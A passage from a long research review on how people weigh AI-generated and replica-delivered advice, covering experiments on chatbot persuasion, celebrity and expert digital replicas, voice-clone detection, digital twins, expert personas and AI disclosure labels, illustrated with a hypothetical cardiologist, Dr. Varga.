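### Experiments in which the content did the work

The model also predicts that a speaker's standing will matter little to people who care about a subject and receive arguments they can follow. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran a preregistered experiment close to this situation. Each of 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, some other belief that most experts would reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used facts and evidence to argue against the belief in a two-round chat. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and also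 varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a human-like style.

On a 0-to-100 scale, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the description of the speaker nor the style made a significant difference. In a statistical comparison, the evidence was more than 500,000 times stronger for an explanation that left both out.

The result held after allowing for participants' suspicions that the "expert" was an AI. In their comments afterwards, 21% of the expert group suspected an AI, 45% clearly took the speaker for a human, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers counted every dropout as unpersuaded.

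The experiment doesn't show what effect a famous name would have, because the expert had no name, face or record. Every participant also received specific evidence about a belief they had chosen themselves, and none heard the expert or the AI simply assert that the belief was false. The result therefore suggests that the label "expert" adds little to good evidence, but it can't show how persuasive the label would be without evidence.

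A speaker's standing can still affect how well a chatbot persuades. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had reason to see a chatbot as politically biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive in the stronger of two treatments. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI", which implies that being seen as AI makes them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues themselves cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections worked better when labelled as a human expert's, so experiments that vary AI labels don't all agree.

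*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested an AI's arguments against the advice of human experts. In the study, 407 people in the United Kingdom read the experts' assessment of the risks of building flood barriers in Harborview, an invented city, and decided whether to approve the risk budget the experts recommended. They then questioned an AI assistant that argued, from a fixed set of points, that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% now rejected it, depending on which of four versions of the assistant they questioned. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

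The four versions differed in tone and in whether they tied their explanations to the participant's job or hobbies. The plain version reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding only praise and emojis, or only personal references, made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. None of these changes had a detectable effect on the decisions.

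Yazan and colleagues suggest that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their design doesn't establish this. The assistant spoke last and answered questions, while the experts had only a fixed text and couldn't reply. No group heard a human make the same objections. The city was fictional, neither side had the right answer, and a bad decision could not have caused a real flood. The experiment does show that an anonymous panel's authority does little to stop people from being swayed by unanswered objections to its advice.

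Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers on questions with right answers. Participants answered 30 puzzles about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser whose position the researchers had assigned. In the experiment that compared the two, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the human 65%. The human advisers were other participants, so the experiment did not test how an AI would compare with an expert such as a cardiologist.

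Their findings on track records bear more directly on expertise. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so a perfect record gave no advantage. A patient who takes aspirin every morning is in a similar position to the participants without feedback, since he may never learn whether it helped or harmed him.

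### How much a famous name should matter

These experiments measure how much weight people give to a speaker. How much they should give depends on what they can work out for themselves and on how well the speaker separates true claims from false ones. In the illustrative example, Dr. Varga endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so she is nine times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true. A reader whose own opinion comes from separate evidence can therefore multiply the odds that a claim is true by nine when she endorses it.

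The table applies this to three readers. It also includes a voice equally likely to be hers or the indiscriminate imitation's, and a famous physicist who comments on medicine and endorses 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones.

| Reader's own confidence in the claim | If Dr. Varga really endorses it | If the voice may be an imitation | If the physicist endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, cannot judge the evidence | 90% | 64% | 60% |
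| 95%, has checked and found it sound | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| 5%, has checked and found an error | 32% | 9% | 7% |

A real endorsement from Dr. Varga should raise a reader's confidence in the claim by 40 percentage points if the reader can't judge the evidence, and by about 4 if the reader has already found it sound. The third reader should take her disagreement seriously and recheck the evidence, but should still think the claim is probably false.

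A famous name therefore deserves the most weight when readers can't assess the claim, when the person is known for good judgment on that kind of question, and when readers can confirm that the person endorsed it. Fame alone meets none of these conditions. A reader with a heart condition should gain much less from the physicist's opinion than from Dr. Varga's, even if the physicist is far better known. Readers have little need for a name when a message gives evidence they can follow, as GPT-4o's messages about conspiracy theories did.

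People can easily give a speaker's name the wrong weight. In a study by Hoogeveen and colleagues, participants found meaningless sentences more credible when they were attributed to a physicist.

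## Experiments with digital replicas of real people

Hovland and Weiss's students saw only a name at the end of an article, whereas a digital replica also presents the person's face and voice and can often answer questions. In experiments, replicas have tended to earn more trust than anonymous computer-generated people but less than the real people they copy.

### A film star at the help desk

In *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on customer service agents with realistic human faces. When an agent looked like a celebrity, people judged it more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, and engaged with it more, even though the likeness did not improve the service. This effect held whether a human or an AI controlled the agent.

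The group had used the same approach in an earlier conference paper, *Celebrity at Your Service*. The researchers made a digital copy of the actor Hugh Jackman with neural rendering, in which a neural network generates lifelike images of a person, and used it as a customer service agent. Users who saw the agent as a celebrity rated its ability, benevolence and integrity more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use the service. The higher rating for ability is odd, because fans may feel that they know Jackman to be kind, but he has no reputation for handling customer complaints. It resembles the extra weight that people might give to a famous physicist's views on medicine.

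Users in the Jackman experiment were more willing to use the service when an AI controlled the agent, even though they thought the AI was less benevolent. So people don't always avoid AI, at least when they want help with a purchase or an account.

Alan Dennis, one of the researchers, has since tested the idea with health advice. The University of Warwick's *Remaking Public Service*, an account of a seminar he gave, describes an experiment in which either the digital Jackman or an unknown digital human talked about skin cancer. People trusted the message more when it came from Jackman and when they could talk with the speaker. Those who trusted it more had a stronger intention to follow its advice, such as getting a skin check. Jackman has spoken publicly about his own treatment for skin cancer, so people may have trusted him for his experience as well as his fame. The project's page, Indiana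 University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, acknowledges that the work raised ethical concerns about manipulating users.

It isn't clear which part of a replica makes people trust it. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Virtual Celebrity Agent Trustworthy in VR?*, showed 30 people virtual versions of Sheldon Cooper, the fictional physicist in *The Big Bang Theory*, that differed in visual style and in whether the voice was cloned or merely synthesised. Visual style affected trust, while the type of voice affected only how realistic and familiar Sheldon seemed. With 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the voice. Anyone who knew the show could also recognise Sheldon by sight, whereas listeners to a phone call or a podcast have to recognise the speaker by voice alone.

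### Forgiving a famous face

People often lose faith in a computer program after a mistake they would excuse in a person, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In both papers on celebrity replicas, people reacted less harshly to an error when the agent looked like a celebrity. In the Jackman experiment, errors damaged trust equally whether a human or an AI was in control.

An anonymous human face does not seem to protect trust after an error. *Trust Me If You Can* (Mücksch, Papen and colleagues, 2026) compared a digital human with a point-and-click menu. Users trusted the digital human more as long as it made no errors, but after errors it lost more trust than the menu did. This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' finding, because they compared two kinds of face rather than a face with a menu. A realistic face may raise users' expectations, so that an error disappoints them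 more, and fame may soften that disappointment. Neither study shows whether a celebrity's replica would lose less trust than a menu.

An error by a replica can be very strong evidence about who is speaking. In the illustrative example, Dr. Varga endorses 10% of false claims and the indiscriminate imitation endorses 90%. Suppose a listener thinks a voice is equally likely to be hers or the imitation's, and then hears it endorse a claim he knows is false. His estimate of the chance that the voice is hers should fall from 50% to 10%. If he excuses the mistake because it came in her voice, he ignores his best evidence that she isn't the one speaking.

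Forgiveness only comes into play when people notice the mistake, and a patient who follows bad medical advice may never do so.

### Replicas of experts and replicas of celebrities

Jackman is famous but not an authority on customer service. Qi, Wang and Tang (2026), in *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase*, studied fame and expertise separately. They compared product recommendations from replicas of experts, replicas of celebrities and realistic digital humans who resembled no particular person, and also compared more and less intelligent versions. The outcomes included cognitive trust, which usually means confidence in someone's competence and reliability, and emotional trust, which has more to do with warmth and attachment.

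| | Less intelligent system | More intelligent system |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | No significant difference between the three | Expert replicas scored highest |
| Emotional trust | Anonymous digital humans scored highest | Expert and celebrity replicas both beat anonymous digital humans |

Overall, celebrity replicas made recommendations more effective mainly through emotional trust, while expert replicas did so through both kinds.

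An expert's likeness did not increase cognitive trust when the system behind it was unintelligent, so people evidently took some account of how the system performed. This gives them only limited protection against bad advice, because they can tell whether a chatbot follows the conversation and answers fluently, but a chatbot that does both may still not know when aspirin is dangerous. A persona built on one of today's leading language models would presumably count as intelligent and so get the full benefit of the expert's identity.

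A hospital trial gives some reason to doubt how much an expert's voice contributes. In *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 180 inpatients in Lanzhou, China, into three groups. One group received the hospital's usual instruction from staff. Another heard recordings in a clone of their physician's voice, made with the physician's permission, and the third heard recordings in a clone of their own voice. Patients then recited what they had learned, scoring an average of 73.2 out of 100 after the usual instruction, 86.7 after the physician's cloned voice and 92.5 after their own.

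The researchers had tailored the recordings to each patient's education, job and worries, which may account for the improvement over the usual instruction. Both cloned-voice groups received this tailored material, yet patients remembered more of it when they heard it in their own voice, which has no medical authority. But the score measured memory rather than trust. All the patients knew that the advice came from the hospital treating them, so they had little reason to rely on the voice for reassurance.

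### An oncologist, a blogger and their avatars

Wang and colleagues compared a replica with the man it copied. They filmed him giving a short talk on pancreatic cancer and the benefits of early screening, then generated an AI avatar of him giving the same talk. In some videos the speaker wore a white coat, and a caption introduced him as Dr. Huang, an oncologist at a top-grade hospital. In others he wore casual clothes and was introduced as Mr. Huang, a short-video blogger. The researchers had adapted the script from a cancer hospital's public materials, but they told all participants that the human speaker had written it.

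The analysis covered 211 people in China, each of whom watched one video. They then rated how much they wanted to book a screening appointment, how willing they were to have the tests and how likely they were to look up nearby hospitals within a week. On a seven-point scale, their intention averaged 5.80 after the video of the real man and 5.44 after the avatar, a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. Both averages are well above the midpoint, but the experiment can't show how much either speaker changed people's intentions because it had no group that saw no video.

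Participants also rated how responsible the speaker was for the information's validity, accuracy and possible consequences. They held the avatar less responsible than the man, and the drop was almost three times as large for the doctor as for the blogger (regression coefficients of −0.54 and −0.19, which aren't points on the seven-point scale). Wang and colleagues call this "detachment of responsibility". People expect a doctor to answer for medical advice but don't extend that expectation to the doctor's avatar. They expect less of a blogger to begin with, so the drop is smaller for the blogger's avatar.

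Perceived responsibility helped to explain why the avatar produced weaker intentions, but ratings of expertise and trustworthiness did not reliably do so. This fits Wang and colleagues' extension of communicative responsibility theory. However, the researchers never varied responsibility directly. Participants rated it in the same questionnaire as their intentions, and people who liked a video may have given high marks throughout. Perceived warmth also explained part of the difference. Wang and colleagues describe responsibility as a full explanation, yet by their estimates it accounts for −0.12 of the avatar's disadvantage and leaves −0.10 unexplained. The remainder was not statistically significant, but that does not show it is zero.

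Only the avatar videos carried a notice saying that AI had generated them, as Chinese regulations require. The weaker intentions could therefore be a reaction to the notice, the avatar, or both. Wang and colleagues excluded 75 of the 286 people who enrolled, more than a quarter, for failing attention or comprehension checks or for finishing unusually quickly or slowly. If the avatar led to more exclusions than the film, or to the exclusion of different kinds of people, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

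A few of the excluded people had misidentified the speaker (the paper gives both six and eight as the number). Some of them may have taken the avatar for the real man, which would make them the most interesting participants in a study of deepfakes.

Participants were told that Dr. Huang had written the avatar's script, so by that account the avatar was not borrowing his credibility. They gave the advice less weight even though a doctor stood behind it. Victims of a deepfake make the opposite mistake when they trust advice as a doctor's although no doctor has approved it.

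### Less trust, but the same willingness to act

A second comparison with human originals found that participants' intention to follow a recommendation was no lower when it came from an avatar. In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori recruited 338 women aged 40 to 80 and gave them a recommendation either to have a mammogram or to start psychotherapy. The recommendation came from a human professional, such as the physician Dr. Elena Ferrini, or from a realistic avatar of the same woman. The researchers told participants that the avatars were AI assistants and gave the avatars their own names, Medai and Luna.

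The women trusted the avatars less than they trusted the humans (5.08 against 5.73 on a seven-point scale) and thought the avatars' information slightly less accurate (5.25 against 5.64). But they intended to act on the advice to about the same degree, at 4.82 for the avatars and 4.72 for the humans. The paper describes the avatars as eerier, but the average scores it reports show the humans as eerier.

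Sartore and Signori conclude that when a message matters to people personally, its content can override their opinion of the source. They didn't run an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore. Based on their means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in intention runs from about 0.27 points in the humans' favor to 0.47 points in the avatars' favor. A loss as large as the 0.36 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The average may also hide different results for mammography and psychotherapy, because the speaker's effect on intention differed significantly between the two.

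The avatars' names may be a better explanation than disclosure for the difference between Sartore and Signori's result and that of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' avatar spoke as Dr. Huang, so viewers could expect a doctor's accountability from it and find it lacking. Sartore and Signori's avatar, Medai, had Dr. Ferrini's face but did not claim to be her. Sartore and Signori instead point to their own full disclosure and suggest that earlier studies concealed the AI or only partly signalled it. However, Wang and colleagues labelled their avatar videos and analysed only participants who correctly identified the speaker.

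The topics may also matter. Wang and colleagues chose pancreatic cancer partly because the public knows little about it. Many women over 40 have already heard the case for mammograms, and those who made up their minds years ago have little reason to care who repeats the advice.

*Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz, 2026) tested the effect of using an avatar separately from the effect of telling viewers that AI made the video. The researchers asked 650 adults in the United States to imagine that they had just had dental implant surgery, then showed them a video of aftercare instructions from a real woman, a realistic avatar or a cartoon-like avatar. They told some of the participants who saw an avatar that AI had generated the video.

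People who were not told about the AI were as likely to say they would follow the realistic avatar's instructions as the real woman's (6.53 against 6.52 out of 7), and the difference fell within the equivalence margin the researchers had set in advance. The cartoon-like avatar scored lower, at 6.27. Telling people about the AI made no clear difference to whether they would follow the instructions, but it did seem to affect their opinion of the dentist. Those who knew they had seen a realistic avatar were 0.31 points less willing to return to the same practice than those who had seen the real woman.

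People may thus accept advice that a professional delivers through an avatar but still think less of the professional. However, nearly everyone said they would follow the instructions, so the speaker could have made little difference to that result. Participants also called the speaker "the lady" or "the presenter" and gave no sign of seeing her as an expert. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of realistic faces than about the effect of a doctor's reputation.

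### The choice of comparison

The main results look contradictory only if one overlooks what each replica was up against.

| Experiment | Replica compared with | Result for the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | A digital human who was not a celebrity | More trust and milder reactions to errors |
| Qi and colleagues | An anonymous digital human | More cognitive and emotional trust for experts' replicas, if the system was intelligent |
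| Wang and colleagues | Film of the same man | Less perceived responsibility and weaker intention to act |
| Sartore and Signori | The human professional | Less trust but a similar intention to act |

People may trust an anonymous digital human least, a replica they recognise as a replica somewhat more, and the real person most, which would explain this pattern. None of these experiments included all three, so the ranking depends on comparing different audiences doing different tasks.

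A replica should be compared with what its maker would otherwise have used. Suppose people's trust in some heart advice is 50 out of 100 when it comes from an anonymous digital human, 60 from a replica of Dr. Varga that they know is artificial, and 70 from Dr. Varga herself. A hospital that could have filmed her loses 10 points by using the replica. A company with no access to her gains 10 points by putting her face on its chatbot, even if it admits the chatbot is artificial. A seller of fake pills gains 20 points if viewers mistake his replica for the real doctor. Evidence that audiences prefer real doctors to avatars is therefore no reason to think deepfakes are harmless.

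The last part of this example assumes that people respond to an undetected replica as they would to the person. *Voice Cloning Using AI vs Traditional Audio Recording for Prerecorded Courses* (Gavoille, Subtil and Nourredine, 2026) provides some support for this. Medical students in France watched lectures with the same slides and script, narrated either by their teacher or by a clone of his voice. Nobody told them that the study concerned the audio. Among the 64 students analysed, average test scores were 51.2 out of 100 with the clone and 51.8 with the recording, and satisfaction was similar.

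One student recognised the voice as AI-generated and was very unhappy about it. The trial was small and measured learning and satisfaction rather than trust. The teacher had also written the lectures and cloned his own voice, so students who thought the words were his were right.

### Wrong advice from an unauthorised replica

The health advice in these experiments was sound, and the errors that people forgave were in customer service. There is much less research on what happens when an unauthorised imitation of an expert gives wrong advice.

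Lee and Hameleers came closest to testing the influence of a trusted face in *Effects of Health related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, an online experiment on cancer prevention. Deepfake videos left people with more false beliefs than written disinformation did, but had no significant effect on fact-checking. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the difference in false beliefs was significant only when the analysis adjusted for false beliefs people already held. Video also differs from text in many ways besides the speaker's identity, so the experiment can't isolate the influence of a trusted face. The review finds limited evidence on everyday exposure, lasting effects on behavior, and patient outcomes.

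A proper test would compare the same advice from a real expert, an unknown person, an obvious avatar of the expert and a deepfake that passes for the expert. Participants would need to know and respect the expert already. Dr. Huang and Dr. Ferrini were strangers to their audiences, so any advantage they had came from their profession. The expert would have to agree to the cloning and help correct the bad advice afterwards, but participants need not know of the agreement while they watch. Each type of speaker should also give good advice to some people and bad advice to others. If a replica raised trust in both equally, it would have made people more confident without helping them tell good advice from bad.

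Four types of speaker and two kinds of advice make eight groups. Researchers would need about 325 people in each group, or 2,600 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups that is half the size of the one Wang and colleagues found in intention. They would need roughly twice as many people to detect a difference of that size between a replica's effect on good advice and its effect on bad advice.

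Measuring reliance would be harder than recruiting participants. Researchers can't let people leave believing they should take aspirin every day, so they can't track who later takes it. They could instead observe a harmless decision that participants make before hearing the correction, such as whether to spend some of their study payment on a second opinion.

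## Model tests: what an imitation reproduces and what it does not

An imitation of Dr. Varga might sound like her, say what she would say, or be right as often as she is, and it can do one of these without the others. A perfect clone of her voice can read out a script she would reject. A model trained on her columns can accurately repeat one of her mistaken opinions. An ordinary medical chatbot may be as reliable as she is and sound nothing like her. Researchers have tested whether imitations sound like the expert far more often than whether they match the expert's views or reliability.

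### Does it sound like the person?

In listening tests, researchers ask people whether two recordings come from the same speaker or whether a recording is AI-generated. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked both questions. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, and played the clones to 604 listeners. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners only about speaker identity, using recordings of 100 public figures and clones made with Cartesia Sonic 3, another commercial system. The table shows how often listeners thought two recordings came from the same person.

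| Pair of recordings | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Both real, same speaker | 100% | 69% |
| One real, one a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Both real, two similar speakers | 11% | 26% |

The lower figure for Cartesia's clones doesn't mean they were worse, because the two tests used different kinds of recordings. The speakers in the ElevenLabs test all recorded themselves with the same web application. The public figures' recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and listeners often failed to recognize that two genuine recordings were of the same person. In both tests, the clones' score was roughly four-fifths of the way from the score for a stranger with a similar voice to the score for the real speaker. But quality varied between clones. For about a quarter of the pairs that included a Cartesia clone of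 the same speaker, most listeners said they were hearing two different people.

People are also poor at recognising artificial voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners caught about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand barely helped. In Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners recognised 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real voices as real, when guessing would have given 50%.

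Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. In October 2024, their listeners judged 58% of ElevenLabs clones and 62% of real voices to be human. In a second experiment, which added synthetic voices not modelled on any particular person, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners also rated the clones about as trustworthy as the real voices (58.9 and 57.1 out of 100). The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every recording, so listeners had fewer clues than usual.

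People did worse than chance when judging scam calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports that only 132 of 352 judgments were correct, and that participants who had received phishing education misjudged an average of 9.6 of 16 clips. With so few clips, a handful of misleading ones could have produced this result.

Most listening tests play short sentences in isolation, and *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) notes that short samples make it harder to hear a speaker's identity or accent drift. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, which viewers of a recorded video cannot do.

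Familiarity with a speaker might help people detect an imitation. The study by Lavan and colleagues used only strangers' voices, and in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials the listener did not identify the public figure, so Dr. Varga's own patients may be harder to fool than these listeners. But people in a detection test know that some of the voices are fake, and someone watching a health video at home usually has no such warning.

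### Does it write like the person?

In an early test of imitating an expert's prose, researchers trained GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, then mixed each of his answers with four of the model's. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People with no background in philosophy did little better than chance.

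Newer models can satisfy expert readers too, at least on style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI models with writers trained in leading American creative writing programs. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, and readers who didn't know which passages were AI-written chose the more faithful imitation. When the 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had only instructions and examples to go on, expert readers chose the AI's passage about 29% of the time.

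The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. Expert readers now preferred the AI's imitation 74% of the time, and general readers 80%. The median cost was $81 per author. An automatic detector that had flagged 97% of the earlier passages as AI-written flagged 3% of the new ones.

The experiment compared the fine-tuned model only with other imitators, so it doesn't show that readers would mistake the model's work for the author's own. The researchers also specified what each passage should contain, so a model can score well without being able to predict what the author would choose to say.

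Imitating someone in conversation is harder. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat by text for three minutes with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person. The participants were expecting imitations, and the real people passed as themselves only 71% of the time. The best prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 25% of the time and GPT-4o 5%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, passed 44% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned it on the person's messages and gave it a searchable memory of their past.

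Without that memory, the small model still passed 42% of the time, so most of its success came from style. People could sometimes tell it was an imitation because it changed the subject or its opinion in the middle of a chat. Such contradictions may be harder for a patient to notice in medical advice than for a friend to notice in a chat about pizza.

Academic prose may be easier to imitate than ordinary speech because academics write more alike. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) used an automatic measure of style to choose which of two 500-word continuations was by the original author rather than by GPT-4o or a Llama model. The measure was right every time for podcast transcripts but only 55% of the time for academic articles. GPT-4o, asked to make the same choice, was right 73% to 87% of the time on the articles, so the imitations still contained clues that the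 style measure missed.

### Does it say what the person would say?

To answer this, researchers need the person's own answers to questions the model hasn't seen. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, collected such answers from 1,784 Americans. These people had already spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, all of one person's earlier answers and had it complete new surveys as that person. They called the result the person's digital twin.

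The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 preregistered sub-studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The table shows the average error converted to a seven-point scale. The correlation measures how well the model predicted which people would score higher than others, with 1 being perfect.

| What the model knew about the person | Average error (points) | Correlation with the person's answers |
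|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 2.2 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| All 500-odd answers | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The full set of answers helped the model rank people, but it brought the twins no measurably closer to what their humans said than age, income, politics and other demographic facts did. Peng and colleagues identified five distortions:

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
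- They relied on demographic stereotypes.
- They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- They had opinions of their own, so to speak, trusting other people more than their humans did and objecting less to hiring algorithms.
- They were too rational and knew too much, tending to answer factual questions perfectly when their humans did not.

Newer models didn't solve the problem. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but the highest correlation from any version, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

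Some of the shortfall comes from the data, since people's responses to a new survey may be hard to predict from their responses to an old one. Even a conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 people's real answers to the same question had a correlation below 0.29.

An expert should be easier to imitate than the survey participants in one respect. Dr. Varga has written about hearts for years, so a persona that gives heart advice can look up her published views, which wasn't possible for the participants. It also doesn't need to predict unrelated preferences, such as her taste in luxury goods.

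The twins' drift towards the model's default opinions is more worrying for an expert. Patients may value Dr. Varga's opinion because she differs from her colleagues on some points. If she is unusually cautious about a certain drug, a persona that drifts to the common view will recommend the drug in her name. The common view may be correct, and the persona's advice then better than her own, but patients will still mistake its advice for hers.

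### Is it as reliable as the person?

Researchers have tested whether giving a model a generic expert role makes its answers more accurate, but no experiment described so far compares a persona's accuracy with that of the expert it imitates.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six openly released models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example from a different test, Mistral 7B correctly calculated that two dice have a 35 in 36 chance of totalling at least 3, but got the probability wrong when given a mathematician's persona.

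Personas did help with tone, format and following instructions. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53% to 71%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts a model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation directly. Two models trained on worked examples of reasoning improved at reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, relevant or not, so the persona's stated expertise was probably not the cause.

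In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The study used 38 expert roles, including a cardiologist. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which instruction had produced them.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
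| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| A simple expert role | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| A detailed role chosen to suit the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The roles made answers seem more expert and harder to read, but no more accurate. Medicine was one of the fields where a detailed role improved the overall score, from 4.39 to 4.46. Across all fields, the detailed role also produced the safest answers. These gains are small, and the AI model that scored the answers may favor longer ones, which the detailed roles produced.

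Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these, and an expert role may reduce their accuracy less. But the instruction "you are a cardiologist" adds no knowledge of cardiology. A persona of Dr. Varga will become more reliable as the underlying model improves, as will a persona of anyone else, so patients can learn little from her name about how reliable the persona is.

### What an audience can check

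Anyone who has heard Dr. Varga on the radio can compare a recording with their memory of her voice, and regular readers can do the same with her prose. But they would have to ask her whether she would give the same advice, and most of them can't judge the advice itself, so they check only the voice or prose and take the advice on trust.

This worked reasonably well when only Dr. Varga could produce ten minutes of fluent medical advice in her voice, but now the likeness can improve while the judgment behind it stays the same. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Dr. Varga's endorsement justifies 90% confidence in a claim and a persona's justifies 64%. If 40% of listeners mistake the persona for her, and the rest recognise it and trust it only as much as they should, listeners' confidence is on average about 10 percentage points too high. If better voice software raises the share who are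 fooled to 80% and the advice stays the same, the excess doubles to about 21 points.

Companies have a reason to improve the likeness first. Customers notice a robotic voice within seconds and may complain, but they may never discover that the persona's advice about aspirin differs from the expert's.

### Where imitation is good enough

Voice cloning is already good enough to record a script that the voice's owner has approved, and it can give people who have lost their speech a voice that resembles their own. Fine-tuned models can imitate a person's style well enough to draft a column or letter for that person to correct. In all these uses, someone with the right knowledge decides what the audience hears or reads.

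Digital twins could help researchers try out a survey before paying for it. Peng and colleagues' twins ranked people on a survey question about as well as a statistical model trained on some 180 real participants' answers to it. The researchers suggest that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of particular people. An expert role can be worth adding to a prompt when someone wants a cautious, structured answer and has another way to check the facts.

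A company that wants to sell advice from a persona of Dr. Varga needs stronger evidence, which it could get by adapting the twin study. She would answer a set of new questions before seeing the persona's replies. The same model would answer them without the persona, to show how much agreement comes from common medical knowledge. She would answer them again a month later, to show how consistent her own answers are. About 300 questions should be enough to tell 80% agreement from 70%. Independent doctors would mark all the answers for accuracy, because she and her persona could agree and both be wrong. Some questions should be ones she would decline to answer, to see whether the persona declines them too.

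## Labelling experiments: what disclosure does to belief

A company that sells advice from a persona of Dr. Varga can tell its customers that software writes the answers. An AI label is a notice that AI made a piece of content, and researchers have tested these labels on articles, pictures, videos and live chatbots. People mostly believe the labels. Whether they then think differently about the content depends on what the label says and what the researchers ask afterwards.

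### Labels that people believed and disregarded

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They chose subjects on which few people hold firm views and corrected the factual errors in the text. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had generated the argument, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about its author.

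Support for the policies moved by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. But the labels did not significantly affect how far support moved, how accurate people thought the argument was, or how willing they were to share it.

The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect, though not a small one. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the shift in support by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed a little under a fifth of the argument's influence. The comparison with the human expert label is less certain, since its interval includes a reduction of up to 2.89 points under the AI label. Older participants reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one, which matters for heart advice aimed at people over sixty.

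The wording may also have hidden an effect. The label called the AI an expert, so the word "expert" could have added some credibility while the mention of AI removed some.

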